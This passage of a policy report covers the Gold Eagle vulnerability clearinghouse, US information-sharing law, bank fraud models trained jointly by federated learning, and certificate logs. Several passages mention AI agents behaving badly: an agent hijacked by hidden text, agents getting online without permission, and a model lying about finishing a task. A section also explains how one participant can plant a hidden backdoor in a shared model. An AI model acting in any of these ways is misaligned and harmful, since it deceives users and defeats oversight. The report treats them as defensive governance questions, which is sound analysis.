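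5. The library's maintainers, who may be volunteers, write a patch. The company that makes the pump controllers then has to build the patched library into its own product. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't explain what commitments, if any, software developers make to write patches.
6. The utility hears about the patch and installs it. The documents leave open which operators hear early. They also offer no plan for equipment that is hard to update, such as pumps that have to keep running all summer.

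Civilian federal agencies have less choice about installing patches, because CISA can issue binding directives to them and the same executive order instructs it to do so. A government department might therefore have to install a patch that is optional for the water utility.

Most of the automation officials have described covers steps 2 to 4, but the last two steps are probably slower. Attackers can use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw, but the security company Mandiant said in March that patches trailed exploits by seven days on average. Ranking D's report in an hour instead of a week would help, but the utility would remain exposed until someone updated its pumps.

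### Who controls the clearinghouse

Accounts of who runs Gold Eagle differ. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it together. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes the clearinghouse as a group of six senior officials. A CISA fact sheet of 14 August calls it "a software capability". The order and the launch statement do not name a director or say who makes daily decisions.

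Membership is just as vague. Mayer Brown notes that the announcement leaves open which AI developers will supply models, which software companies will confirm and fix flaws, and which operators will see the findings. The announcement also doesn't specify how the programme will choose software to test. That choice matters to a small utility because a committee of large banks and AI companies might overlook pump controllers.

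The government also has not said how long findings stay inside the group, or whether a participating software company may warn its own customers in the meantime. CERT/CC has traditionally published a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. If Gold Eagle kept to that limit, outsiders would at least know the longest they might have to wait. A longer period would give maintainers more time to write a patch, but operators outside the group would unknowingly run vulnerable software for longer.

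The NSA's involvement makes secrecy harder to accept. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and unpatched flaws help it break in. Neither the order nor the launch statement rules out using a reported flaw before the patch is ready. Foreign maintainers of open-source software may well want a public promise against this before they send anything.

Neither document gives private members a vote, a board seat or a veto. Their only power is to withhold cooperation. D can keep a finding to itself or send it straight to the maintainers, and the maintainers can decline to write a patch. Withholding cooperation gives companies some influence, because the government needs their findings, but it is a crude way to object to one decision about timing. D could put a handling label on its report, though the government has not said whether Gold Eagle would honour it. Ostrom's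 principle is that people affected by the rules should be able to help change them, and private members have no obvious way to do so here.

### Whether coordination is worth having

The security experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month after the launch were mostly sceptical. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He said Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness, and the administration should restaff that agency and rebuild its relationships. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned why the government had built something separate.

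Gold Eagle has several private counterparts: Lightwell, launched by IBM and Red Hat; Akrites, created by the Linux Foundation; and Athena, created by the software security company Chainguard. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, doubts that many people will report to Gold Eagle first, but thinks it could be useful when a flaw needs national coordination. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security products, so they have some interest in a smaller role for government. Lorenc's view is more persuasive because he still accepts a role for government.

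Capacity is a more serious problem than duplication. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote international standards on handling vulnerabilities, says CERT/CC lacks funding for enough analysts. Reports might wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

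Moussouris and the Congressional Research Service both warn that a central store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for attackers. Even specialists find it difficult to keep one secure. In a post for Luta Security, Moussouris mentions that access keys to CISA's Amazon cloud account had sat in a public code repository for six months. D could reduce the danger by sending a description of the flaw without the working exploit, but validation would then take longer.

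Moussouris still thinks a well-run clearinghouse would be valuable, because it could remove duplicates and false reports before they reach maintainers. Suppose 20 companies run similar models over the same library, and each finds the same 50 flaws. The maintainers receive 1,000 reports and, at half an hour each, need 500 hours to read them. If all 20 companies report through a clearinghouse that removes duplicates, the maintainers receive 50 reports and need 25 hours.

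But if only five of the companies take part, the maintainers receive 50 reports from the clearinghouse and 750 from the other fifteen, a saving of 20%. The real saving would be smaller, because different models find different flaws and people can dismiss an obvious duplicate in less than half an hour. Moussouris says that coordination of scanning, similarly, "only works on the people inside the tent".

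Advice to operators depends less on how many companies contribute. The government knows much about which industries hostile states and criminal groups are targeting, and can tell a utility which of forty waiting patches to install first. The experts were most supportive of this part of the plan. Gold Eagle could advise operators reasonably well with few private members, but it would have to avoid sending so many warnings that small utilities stop reading them, which is a common problem with threat feeds.

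By early December 2026, nearly five months after its launch, Gold Eagle appeared to have published no results, including any count of reports or patches or any example of an attack it had prevented. In August, Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline, since otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped. Useful measures that would not reveal unfixed flaws would include the share of reports that are duplicates, the median time from a report to a patch, and the time until operators install the patch.

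### What a report could cost the sender

Suppose a bank's AI tool finds a flaw in the bank's customer website on 1 March, and the bank reports it to Gold Eagle the same day. In May, thieves use the flaw to steal customers' data. The bank does not install a fix until 1 June. The customers' lawyers have a dated document showing that the bank knew about the flaw, and a regulator may ask why the fix took three months.

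*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer who warns of both risks. The Treasury's role makes the second risk worse because its Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. PYMNTS's *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' AI Cybersecurity Initiative* adds that Gold Eagle could eventually influence how regulators judge banks' management of cyber risk. Such fears make firms less willing to share, much as they did in the ten-firm example.

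The main protection is the 2015 information-sharing law, formally the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Lawyers usually call it CISA 2015, although it has no special connection with the agency of the same initials. It offers a safe harbour with four main parts, listed here with their limits:

| Risk | What the act does | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims over sharing or receiving covered information | Claims over the flaw itself or the late repair |
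| Antitrust | Rivals may exchange covered information for cybersecurity | Exchanges about prices, release dates and other business matters |
| Public-records requests | Agencies do not have to release what companies share | The company's own copy, which a court can order it to produce |
| Regulation | Governments generally may not use shared information to regulate lawful activity | Its use to inform cybersecurity rules |

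The lawsuit clause, which the Internet Security Alliance reproduces, covers claims "for the sharing or receipt" of information. A customer therefore cannot win damages from the bank for telling the government about the flaw, but can still sue over the three months it took to fix it. That limit seems reasonable, because otherwise a company could escape liability for any weakness by reporting it. But it means the act cannot remove most of what worries the bank's lawyers.

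The bank also has to use the right channel. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, another Wiley analysis, explains that companies sharing with the government get liability protection only if they use the Department of Homeland Security's process. Carlton Fields' *Share What You Know* lists four accepted routes: Automated Indicator Sharing, a web form, an email to the department's cybersecurity center, and an ISAC or similar body. A report sent directly to the Treasury would probably not qualify.

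VINCE is harder to classify. The act also protects sharing between private organisations, and Carnegie Mellon is a private university, so a report through VINCE may qualify on that ground. A court might instead treat it as a report to the government. The bank would then have to show that VINCE counts as part of the department's process, which is plausible because CISA belongs to the department and uses VINCE for its own disclosures. The Treasury and CISA could reduce the doubt with a short public notice. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said that getting companies to take part could be one of the biggest challenges and that there was limited detail on protections.

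### Whether the act covers agent traces

The act protects only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", but the first term is broader in law than in ordinary security work. Under the U.S. Code (2020), it includes information about a vulnerability, a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker, and the harm from an incident, including what the attacker took. D's report about the library clearly meets this definition.

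An agent trace fits the definition only in part. In the invented case, the hidden text that hijacked firm A's agent resembles a trick on a legitimate user. Congress was presumably thinking of people who click on bad links, and a court would have to decide whether an agent is a "user". Even if it isn't, the hidden text and the commands the agent ran at firm C are probably covered, because the definition also includes any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat.

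The rest of the trace is less likely to qualify. It may contain supplier prices, customers' names and dozens of harmless steps that don't describe the attack. A would have to remove personal information not directly related to the threat, and a cautious lawyer would cut much more. But investigators may need some of the harmless steps to see what A told the agent to do and when its behaviour changed. The act therefore protects a selected extract better than the complete record that would be useful to a shared audit network.

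The important term for misbehaving models is "cybersecurity threat", which the act defines as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition doesn't require a human attacker or a malicious motive. It would almost certainly cover the Hugging Face break-in. The events at OpenAI in May are less clear, because the agents got online without entering anyone else's system, but the words "may result" could include them.

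A model that lies to its user about having finished a task, or explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, is generally not a threat to an information system. The act would therefore not protect reports of such behaviour, even if they were useful to other developers. The act's definitions, as published on CustomsMobile, also exclude conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. That could exclude some distillation campaigns, but those that use fraudulent accounts may involve more than a breach of terms.

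### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025, and has since passed short extensions. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful" in two years. The latest extension became law on 2 September 2026 and runs until 11 December.

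Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The administration also wants a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the act again, to 19 March 2027. Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, which might make a longer renewal easier.

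Short extensions of the act cause particular trouble for vulnerability reporting, because a company needs time to agree on procedures with its lawyers, and a flaw it finds in November may still need coordination in January. If the act lapsed on 11 December, it would still protect reports made before then, but not later ones. The safest response for the company is to wait, which leaves the flaw unfixed.

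### The task force without CISA

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a federal task force on AI security, the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force will coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. CISA is "nowhere to be seen" in the project.

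CISA's omission from the task force is odd because the agency runs Automated Indicator Sharing, helps run Gold Eagle and belongs to the department whose process carries the act's liability protection. The task force can consult CISA without making it a member, but if it designs a new reporting channel without the agency, it could easily create one that the act does not protect.

The task force has set up three subcommittees, on coordination with private infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). At a meeting on 12 November, members discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and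 share cybersecurity information. The meeting produced no rule or new legal protection.

Agencies could offer some reassurance without Congress by promising to keep voluntary reports away from their own investigators, much as NASA's aviation system does. But Executive Order 14409 also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A probably did not commit a crime, because the main US computer-crime law generally requires intent and A's agent was only supposed to compare prices. A's lawyers would still hesitate to send the trace to a body with a law-enforcement subcommittee. An agency's promise also would not stop C from suing A, because only Congress can change the federal law on such private claims.

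## Fraud-detection models run jointly by banks

Some banks have tried training one fraud-detection model together, which each bank then runs on its own customers' payments. This is closer cooperation than in an ISAC, the Frontier Model Forum or Gold Eagle, which pass information from one organisation to others and leave each recipient to decide alone what to do with it. The fraudsters are mostly people, but an AI defence run by several organisations would raise the same questions about who sees the data, who could corrupt the model and who can switch it off. As of December 2026, these projects appear to be trials or finished experiments, and most have used invented data.

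Banks want a joint model because stolen money moves between them quickly. Gan Kim Yong, chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, said in a speech that nobody can contain scams if "each institution sees only its part of the transaction chain" (Chiang, 2026, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*).

### Training a model without pooling the data

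Federated learning sends the model to where the data is held. A fraud model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that turn the details of a payment into a risk score. Suppose three banks, A, B and C (not the firms in the invented intrusion), train a model together, and one of its weights is currently 50.

1. A central server sends the current model to each bank.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own past payments, which its staff have labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Training shifts the weights so that the scores fit the labels better.
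3. Each bank works out how far the weight moved. It rose by 4 at A, 7 at B and 1 at C. These changes are the banks' updates.
4. The banks send their updates to the server and keep their payment records.
5. The server averages the updates, (4 + 7 + 1) / 3 = 4, and moves the shared weight to 54.
6. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins. Training can take hundreds of rounds.

UK Finance's *How federated learning strengthens fraud detection in 2025* describes the same cycle and adds that the banks encrypt their updates. Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud* reports that Swift manages the central server in its version. Servers often give more weight to banks with more payments. That usually makes the average more reliable, but the average can then barely reflect a fraud that only a small bank has seen.

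With federated learning of this kind, the joint model can learn from bank A's cases what a mule account (an account that passes on stolen money) looks like, and then recognise one at bank C. But the banks' records remain separate. If a thief moves money from A to B to C, each bank trains only on its own part of the route, and averaging the updates doesn't reconstruct the whole route. Tracing a particular sum from bank to bank requires matching the accounts, which takes a different design and usually more disclosure.

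### What the trials measured

Swift, a payments network owned by its member banks, ran the main federated trial (Swift, 2025). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has tested the matching approach in two simulations, described in *Project Aurora Phase 2* and *Project Hertha*. MAS (2026) announced a trial with real payments.

| Project | What the institutions combine | Data | Baseline | Result |
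|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, 2025 | Model updates from 13 institutions | 10 million artificial transactions | A model trained at one institution | Twice as effective at finding known frauds |
| Aurora, first phase | Payment data, in several arrangements | Simulated: 29 institutions in six countries, over 155,000 accounts | Institutions working alone | Three times as much money laundering found, up to 80% fewer false alarms |
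| Hertha | A payment system's risk scores and banks' own models | Simulated: 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions | Banks working alone | 49% of illicit accounts found, against 44% |
| Singapore, 2026 | Transaction records from five banks | Real historical payments | Not announced | None published yet |

Swift's result is hard to interpret because Swift gave no absolute rates. A model that is twice as effective might find 10% of frauds where the other found 5%, or 90% where the other found 45%. Swift also didn't report false alarms, and a model can catch more fraud by flagging more payments. Swift's claim covers only known frauds, so the trial provides no evidence about new ones. In a second experiment, banks used privacy technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts with one another in real time, which is closer to tracing where money goes. Swift said this could speed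 up investigations but reported no measurements.

Hertha, a joint project with the Bank of England, is much more informative. Its designers divided the simulated customers among eight banks and planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Each bank had full data on its own customers, while the payment system had data on every bank's payments, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. On its own, the payment system found 39% of the illicit accounts, fewer than the banks did. Detection improved when the banks fed the payment system's risk score into their own models and learned from past cases when to rely on it.

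Five more accounts in every hundred is a modest gain for the effort of building such a system, and BIS calls the improvement material but small. The gain was larger for three types of scheme that the designers had left out of the training examples, where detection rose from 33% to 41%. The network view also helped more with schemes that ran through many accounts at several banks, which are the hardest for a single bank to detect.

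Aurora's threefold gain is far larger than Hertha's, probably in large part because the two projects used different baselines. Hertha gave its isolated banks a good machine-learning model and clean labels. Many real banks do worse, and some reports put false alarms at up to 95% of a typical system's alerts. Aurora also covered cross-border payments, of which isolated institutions see even less. It compared isolated, national and cross-border views of the payments, according to Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering*. In both projects, though, the models had to detect crimes that experts had written into the data. Real launderers can change their methods once they learn what the model detects.

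The Singapore trial could resolve some of these doubts because it uses real payments. Five banks have put past transactions into an environment that MAS controls, with hashes in place of account numbers, so that only the bank that supplied a record can identify the account. MAS limits access to authorised staff, monitors them continuously and will delete all the data when the trial ends. The staff controls matter as much as the hashes, because account numbers are short enough that someone could recover them from their hashes by guessing. The trial was still running in November 2026. MAS plans a design study in early 2027 on the governance and operating model of a permanent system.

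None of the four appears to have become a live joint model by early December 2026. Swift planned to recruit more banks and then repeat its tests on real transactions, but it does not seem to have published results from that phase. The nearest thing in daily use is a service that Swift launched in 2025 and runs itself. It uses AI to flag suspicious payments for small and medium-sized institutions.

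#### Agreeing on what counts as fraud

Joint training needs labels that mean the same thing at every bank. Hertha's payment system found 39% of illicit accounts when it trained on labelled past cases. It found only 6% when it looked for unusual patterns without labels, and more than nine in ten of those alerts were wrong. Banks therefore need to keep reporting how their investigations ended, or the model will get worse as criminals adapt.

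US payment firms have plenty of fraud data but don't agree on what it means, according to PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026), and the standards committee X9 has set up a forum to work on the problem. Suppose a customer is tricked into sending money to a thief. Bank A labels the payment as fraud, while bank B, which counts only payments the customer did not authorise, labels an identical one as legitimate. The two banks' updates to a shared model then push the same weight in opposite directions, and may cancel out when averaged, so that the model learns nothing from either payment.

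### Hiding each bank's update

Even if each bank keeps its payment data to itself, its model updates can reveal something about that data. If one weight responds to transfers to a particular country and only B's update changes it, whoever runs the server can infer something about B's customers. Secure aggregation addresses this by revealing only the sum of the banks' updates.

Every pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One bank adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. For example, the masks might be 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C.

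| Bank | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 +3 | 17 |
| B | 7 | −10 +5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −3 −5 | −7 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 17, 2 and −7. When it adds these numbers, the masks cancel, leaving the true total of 12, so it can compute the average of 4 without seeing any bank's update.

With masks this small, the server could still infer a little from the numbers it receives. Real systems draw masks from a very large range and let the arithmetic wrap round, like hours on a clock. If the numbers wrap round at 1,000, C would send 993 instead of −7, and the total, 17 + 2 + 993 = 1,012, would wrap round to 12. If every mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, the server learns nothing about C from 993 alone.

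The method is weaker in small groups. Bank A knows its own update and the total, so it knows that B and C contributed 8 between them. If A and C share their updates with each other, they can work out B's exactly. Each bank's update is much better hidden in a group of thirteen than in a group of three, unless most of the banks collude.

The total is also wrong if a member drops out. If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the server has 17 + 2 = 19, but the two updates add up to only 11. The extra 8 is the sum of the two masks that C's number would have cancelled. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) solves this by having each participant split its secrets among the others in advance. If enough of them remain, they can rebuild C's masks and remove them. But C's message might only be late, and a server that had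 the masks 3 and 5 could turn C's −7 back into its real update, 1. Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own, and the others help the server remove only one of the two kinds of mask for any given participant.

### The poisoned update that nobody can see

Suppose a criminal group has bribed an engineer at C to make the model ignore a certain kind of transfer, which requires lowering the shared weight. C submits −29 instead of 1. The total becomes 4 + 7 − 29 = −18 and the average −6, so the weight falls to 44 instead of rising to 54, even though the other two banks submitted increases.

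If the server could see the updates, it could easily defend against false ones by using the median, the middle value, instead of the average. The median of 4, 7 and −29 is 4, so C's false number would do almost no damage. But with masks on the clock of 1,000, C sends 963 instead of 993, and both look like random numbers to the server, so secure aggregation hides C's sabotage just as effectively as it protects the honest banks' customers.

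A careful attacker can also plant a hidden flaw without making the whole model worse. In *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020), Bagdasaryan and colleagues had one participant implant a hidden behaviour in a single round. The joint model then gave the attacker's chosen answer on 100% of the trigger inputs and still did its main task well. A fraud model with such a flaw could pass every routine test and still approve any payment with a certain phrase in the reference field.

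Several defences recover some of the lost visibility, at a price.

A limit on the size of updates can be enforced even when the server cannot read them. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023), each participant attaches a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within an agreed bound. With a bound of 8, C can submit −8 at worst, which makes the total 3 and the average 1. C can no longer reverse the update, but it still cancels three-quarters of that round's learning and can do the same in the next. Lycklama and colleagues found that such limits stop some severe attacks but work poorly against attacks on rare inputs, because a useful model has to memorise rare cases. This is a problem for banks because nearly all fraud is rare. In Hertha's data, for example, 0.04% of transactions were criminal.

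The server can also add up the updates in small groups. For example, twelve banks could form four groups of three, and the server could flag any group whose total is far from the others. Each bank would have less privacy, because its update would be combined with only two others instead of eleven. If one bank were dishonest, the two honest banks in its group would also fall under suspicion.

Confidential computing moves the check into a sealed part of a processor, which can open the updates, compare them and release only the result. Google Cloud says its work with Swift combines this with federated learning. The banks then rely on the hardware to keep the updates secret. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current versions of the technology. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, but they needed physical access to the server.

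Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that large federated systems resist poisoning well in practice, even with simple defences. But they were considering networks of phones, where an attacker can realistically control only a tiny share of the devices. One corrupt bank among Swift's 13 would make up almost 8% of the members.

Banks have an advantage over phones because they know one another and can sign contracts. Each bank could sign a hash of its unmasked update and keep the update. If the model later went wrong, the members could vote to open the updates from one round, compare each with its hash and find out which bank had sent what. This would not prevent the first attack, but a bank couldn't poison the model without leaving evidence, and a bank that claimed to have lost its copy would have to explain the loss. For a dozen regulated firms, this arrangement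 and a limit on the size of updates are probably more useful than a more sophisticated algorithm.

### Decisions the members have to share

A joint model also needs rules about who may change it and what happens when it is wrong. This table shows one possible set of rules for seven banks.

| Decision | Why one bank should not take it alone | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A new member can study the model and learn what gets past it | Five of seven approve |
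| Model updates | Every bank runs the result | Five of seven approve, after testing it on their own cases |
| Alert thresholds | Criminals move to the bank with the laxest setting | Five of seven set a minimum; any bank may be stricter |
| Emergency rollback | A faulty model can block honest payments at every bank | Three of seven, for 24 hours |
| Expulsion | The others lose a source of data, and the expelled bank knows how the model works | Five of the other six approve |
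| Liability for false alarms | The bank that upset the customer may not have caused the error | The bank that acted pays first and can claim on a common fund |

Setting an alert threshold means choosing between missing more crimes and flagging more legitimate customers. When Hertha's payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong, or about 25 accounts. When it flagged 10,000, it caught 51% of the illicit accounts, but 73% of the flags were wrong, or about 7,300 legitimate customers. A bank with few investigators might reasonably prefer the first setting, but if it were the only bank to do so, it would soon attract more than its share of mule accounts.

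Liability is harder to assign when banks share a model. Suppose bank 2 freezes a bakery's account for a week because the model gave the account a high score, and the score came from mislabelled cases at bank 6. The bakery will sue bank 2, which made the decision. With secure aggregation, bank 2 cannot show where the error came from unless the members reveal their individual updates. Paying small claims from a common fund avoids that investigation. But careful banks then pay for careless ones, so the members would need a way to charge more to a bank whose labels are often wrong.

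Expelling a bank doesn't undo its effect on the model. The remaining banks may have to go back to a version from before the problem began and retrain it without the expelled bank.

### Five signatures out of seven

Threshold approval can enforce most of these rules in software. Each proposed model has a version number and a hash. A member approves the model by signing both, and every bank's system refuses to load a model with fewer than five valid signatures. If n members belong and k must sign, then n − k can be absent, n − k + 1 can block a proposal, and any two groups that each approve something must have at least 2k − n members in common. For seven members:

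| Signatures required | Members who may be absent | Members who can block | Smallest overlap between two approving groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The overlap prevents the group from approving two conflicting proposals. Suppose banks 3 and 4 are dishonest. They want banks 1, 2 and 5 to approve one version 12 of the model, and banks 5, 6 and 7 to approve another version 12 that ignores a certain fraud. Each proposal needs five signatures. Banks 3 and 4 will sign both, but bank 5 is honest and signs only one model for each version number, so the second proposal fails. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so with at most two dishonest banks, at least one honest bank is in both.

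Five is also the only threshold at which two dishonest banks among the seven members can neither get conflicting versions approved nor block business. With a threshold of four, two conflicting versions could both be approved if a single dishonest bank signed each of them. With six, two dishonest banks could block everything by refusing to sign. The members have to recalculate the threshold whenever a bank joins or leaves. If they expel one bank and keep the threshold at five, any two of the remaining six can block all business.

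The signatures show that five banks approved a model, but they don't guarantee that the model is sound. Each bank should test it on recent cases from its own files before signing. These tests would reveal whether the model had become generally worse or missed a fraud that some member had already seen, but they would not reveal a hidden trigger that appears in no bank's files.

#### When five signatures take too long

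Requiring more banks to approve a change makes bad changes harder to pass but also delays urgent ones. Suppose a new model starts blocking salary payments on a Sunday night, and each of the seven banks has a 50% chance of having someone with signing authority available within the hour. If those chances are independent, a threshold of five banks could be met within the hour 23% of the time, a threshold of three 77% of the time, and a threshold of two 94% of the time.

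Members can handle this by giving a smaller group a narrow, temporary power. For example, any three banks could return everyone to the last approved model for 24 hours, but they could not install a new model, change the membership or renew the rollback themselves. The rollback would end after 24 hours unless five members had confirmed it, which gives the other banks' staff time to get to work.

Requiring three signatures is better than requiring two. Two would be faster still, but the two dishonest banks could then roll back the model without any honest bank's agreement. The worst a misguided group of three can do is run last month's model for a day, during which criminals who know about the rollback could exploit whatever that model missed. Any bank should also be free to stop acting on the model's alerts for its own customers at any time, without asking permission.

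### The Dutch scheme that the law overtook

Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) got further than any of the trials, but its owners closed it down. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded it in July 2020 (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). It combined the five banks' transaction data to look for signs of money laundering that none of them could see alone. Its design was the opposite of federated learning because the banks sent the records themselves to a central company.

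TMNL started before it had a secure legal basis. Dutch law barred banks from outsourcing their transaction monitoring, and the project depended on a bill that parliament had not passed. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* described the bill, which would lift the ban and let banks exchange details of all transactions. The central bank and two ministries supported the project.

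Meanwhile, privacy bodies, including the Dutch data-protection authority, criticised the scheme as a form of mass surveillance, according to the Dutch publisher Nextens. In February 2024 the campaign group Human Rights in Finance.EU asked the central bank to act against all five banks for illegal outsourcing. When the central bank had not acted by April, the group sent it a formal notice of default, *In gebreke stelling en 3 WOO-verzoeken HRIF.EU aan DNB* (2024).

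European law then settled the matter. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation does allow institutions to monitor transactions together, and in some ways it is more generous than the Dutch bill. An official Dutch comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*, lists the differences:

| | Dutch bill | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | All firms with anti-money-laundering duties in the EU, and public bodies |
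| Whose data | All customers, except private individuals' transactions under €100 | Higher-risk customers, and those who need further checks to find out |
| What data | Transactions, but not reports of unusual ones | Customer details, owners, transactions and, with permission, suspicious transactions |
| Check before starting | None | Supervisors verify the safeguards |
| Use of algorithms | No automatic decisions, and no algorithms whose results nobody can trace | No AI or algorithms without human intervention |

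TMNL stopped its existing work because of the issue in the second row. O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* that the banks decided in July 2024 that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation. The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024) described the decision more mildly, as a halt to existing work and a redesign for rules that take effect in mid-2027. Neither article cites the technology as a reason for the decision.

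The restriction removes much of the benefit of a pooled system. Suppose dirty money passes through five accounts in a row, and only the first and last belong to higher-risk customers. The shared data then contains the first and last payments but not the two that connect them. Mule accounts often belong to students or other people with unremarkable records, whom a bank would not class as higher-risk until after the money had moved. A model also needs data on many ordinary payments to learn what they look like.

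The critics still had a strong case. The Dutch bill would have let a company most customers had never heard of analyse every business transaction, and every private one of €100 or more, in case a few of those customers were criminals. Hashing or coding the names makes this less intrusive, but someone still has to identify the person behind a suspicious code. TMNL also published too little about its results for outsiders to judge whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

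Federated learning would have met part of the objection, since the payments of low-risk customers could have stayed at their own banks. But it might not have satisfied the regulation, because a model update can contain traces of the customer data used to train it, and a lawyer could argue that sending the update shares that data. Federated learning also would not have traced money from bank to bank, which was TMNL's purpose. A design like Hertha's looks more promising, because the payment system already handles the payments and would send the banks only risk scores. Its operators would still need a legal basis to analyse the payments.

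Dutch banks still want to exchange information. Their association, the NVB, has asked the government to let several institutions do so before the EU rules apply, perhaps in a supervised test environment. Singapore's project started in such an environment, supplied by the regulator, which limited the trial to past payments that it will delete. The project will therefore take longer to become useful than TMNL did, but it is less likely to need a different law after four years of work.

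American banks face a milder form of the same uncertainty. In June 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, clarified what fraud data banks may share with one another to stop scams. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, welcomed the clarification but wants Congress to put the protection into law (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). A law would matter for a joint model, which takes years to build, because an agency can withdraw its guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

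## Public certificate logs as a shared audit network

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It is the closest thing to a shared audit network in daily use. Anyone can check which certificates a company has logged without asking its permission, whereas the banks in the joint fraud trials had to choose partners and agree terms before sharing anything. The mathematics would work just as well for AI audit records, but keeping those records confidential would be harder, and so would getting organisations to log them at all.

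### DigiNotar's missing records

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements after checking that the applicant controls the site. A browser trusts every authority on its maker's list, and any of them can sign a certificate for any site, so one careless or hacked authority puts everyone at risk.

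In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. According to *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it could find, and by the end of July thought it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which somebody used for most of August to pose as Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, which is only a rough guide to the number of people affected.

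DigiNotar's own records were little help because the logs sat on servers that the intruder controlled. Investigators found signs of tampering, so the absence of a suspicious entry proved nothing. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), notes that the google.com certificate's serial number did not appear in the company's records at all. Fox-IT eventually listed 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar, which later went bankrupt, did not immediately tell its customers or the government about the attack, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

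Google was in much the same position as firm C in the hypothetical intrusion, because the evidence was in records it could neither see nor trust.

### Who does what

A team led by Google introduced Certificate Transparency in 2013. It takes the record out of the authority's sole control and divides the work among four roles:

- A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several public logs.
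- A log operator adds the certificate to a list that can only grow, and returns a signed receipt.
- A monitor reads the logs and looks for certificates that a site's owner did not request. Some companies monitor their own names, and others pay a service to do it.
- A browser rejects any certificate that arrives without enough receipts.

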